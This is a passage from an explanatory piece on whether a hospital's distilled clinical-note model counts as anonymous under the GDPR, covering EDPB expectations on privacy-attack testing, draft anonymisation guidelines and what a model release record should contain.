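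The Board gives no numerical limit, so a hospital can't point to an AUROC that would satisfy it. A student like the one with the 74% result would be hard to defend, especially if all the members had attended an HIV clinic. The hospital could argue that the attack requires the patient's record, the teacher, the training settings and eight reference models. This is reasonable for a student that only staff can use, but much weaker for one that anyone can download. The Board expects different levels of testing for the two cases. It also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, so limiting queries isn't enough.

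The opinion lists attacks that a hospital could test against: membership inference, inferring a person's attributes, exfiltration, repetition of training text, model inversion and reconstruction. The last two try to rebuild training data from what the model reveals. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the hospital took effective measures, it may conclude that the hospital has broken the GDPR's accountability rule.

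Anonymity would help the hospital share its student model, but the GDPR would still apply when the hospital uses the model to sort a new patient's note. The opinion also does not cover the stricter rules for sensitive categories of data, such as health records.

The opinion relies partly on guidance from 2014 that the Board is now replacing. The EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July, and the consultation closed on October 30. In the draft, the EDPB proposes three criteria: nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. An organisation can apply them to each possible recipient separately, or choose a simpler, stricter approach that doesn't distinguish between recipients.

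According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data could be anonymous for one party and personal for another. If regulators applied this to models, the hospital's student might be anonymous to a stranger but not to the hospital, which still has the notes. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026) points out that a legal ban on identifying people can count towards anonymity, but a ban in a contract carries less weight. A licence that forbids users to attack the student would therefore be a poor substitute for testing it.

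On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that would make it easier to use personal data to train AI (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The change isn't yet law, and even if it passes, permission to train on a note wouldn't make the resulting model anonymous.

### The release record

The Board's list of documents is a good basis for a release record, even outside the EU. For the hospital's student, the record should contain:

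- the exact version of the student, its starting model, the teacher and the training settings, including any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and whether they cover a note or a patient
- the number of notes, their period and clinics, how staff removed identifiers, and which companies received the notes
- the attackers that the hospital considered and what it assumed they would know
- who ran each test, when and how, and how they chose the members and non-members
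- the results for the student and all three comparison models, with margins of error, the canary results and the figures for the most exposed groups
- the attacks that nobody tried
- the data protection officer's advice, the remaining risks, and the name of the person who approved the release

Anyone who receives the student should get a summary, but the hospital should keep the list of members confidential, because it identifies patients and would help someone build a better attack. The reference models and the directly tuned model were also trained on real notes, so the hospital should delete them or protect them as carefully as it protects the notes.

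The record should also state when the hospital will test the student again. The hospital should retest after any further training, before giving the student to a wider group, and when researchers publish a stronger attack on the same kind of model. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to start with a small group of users.
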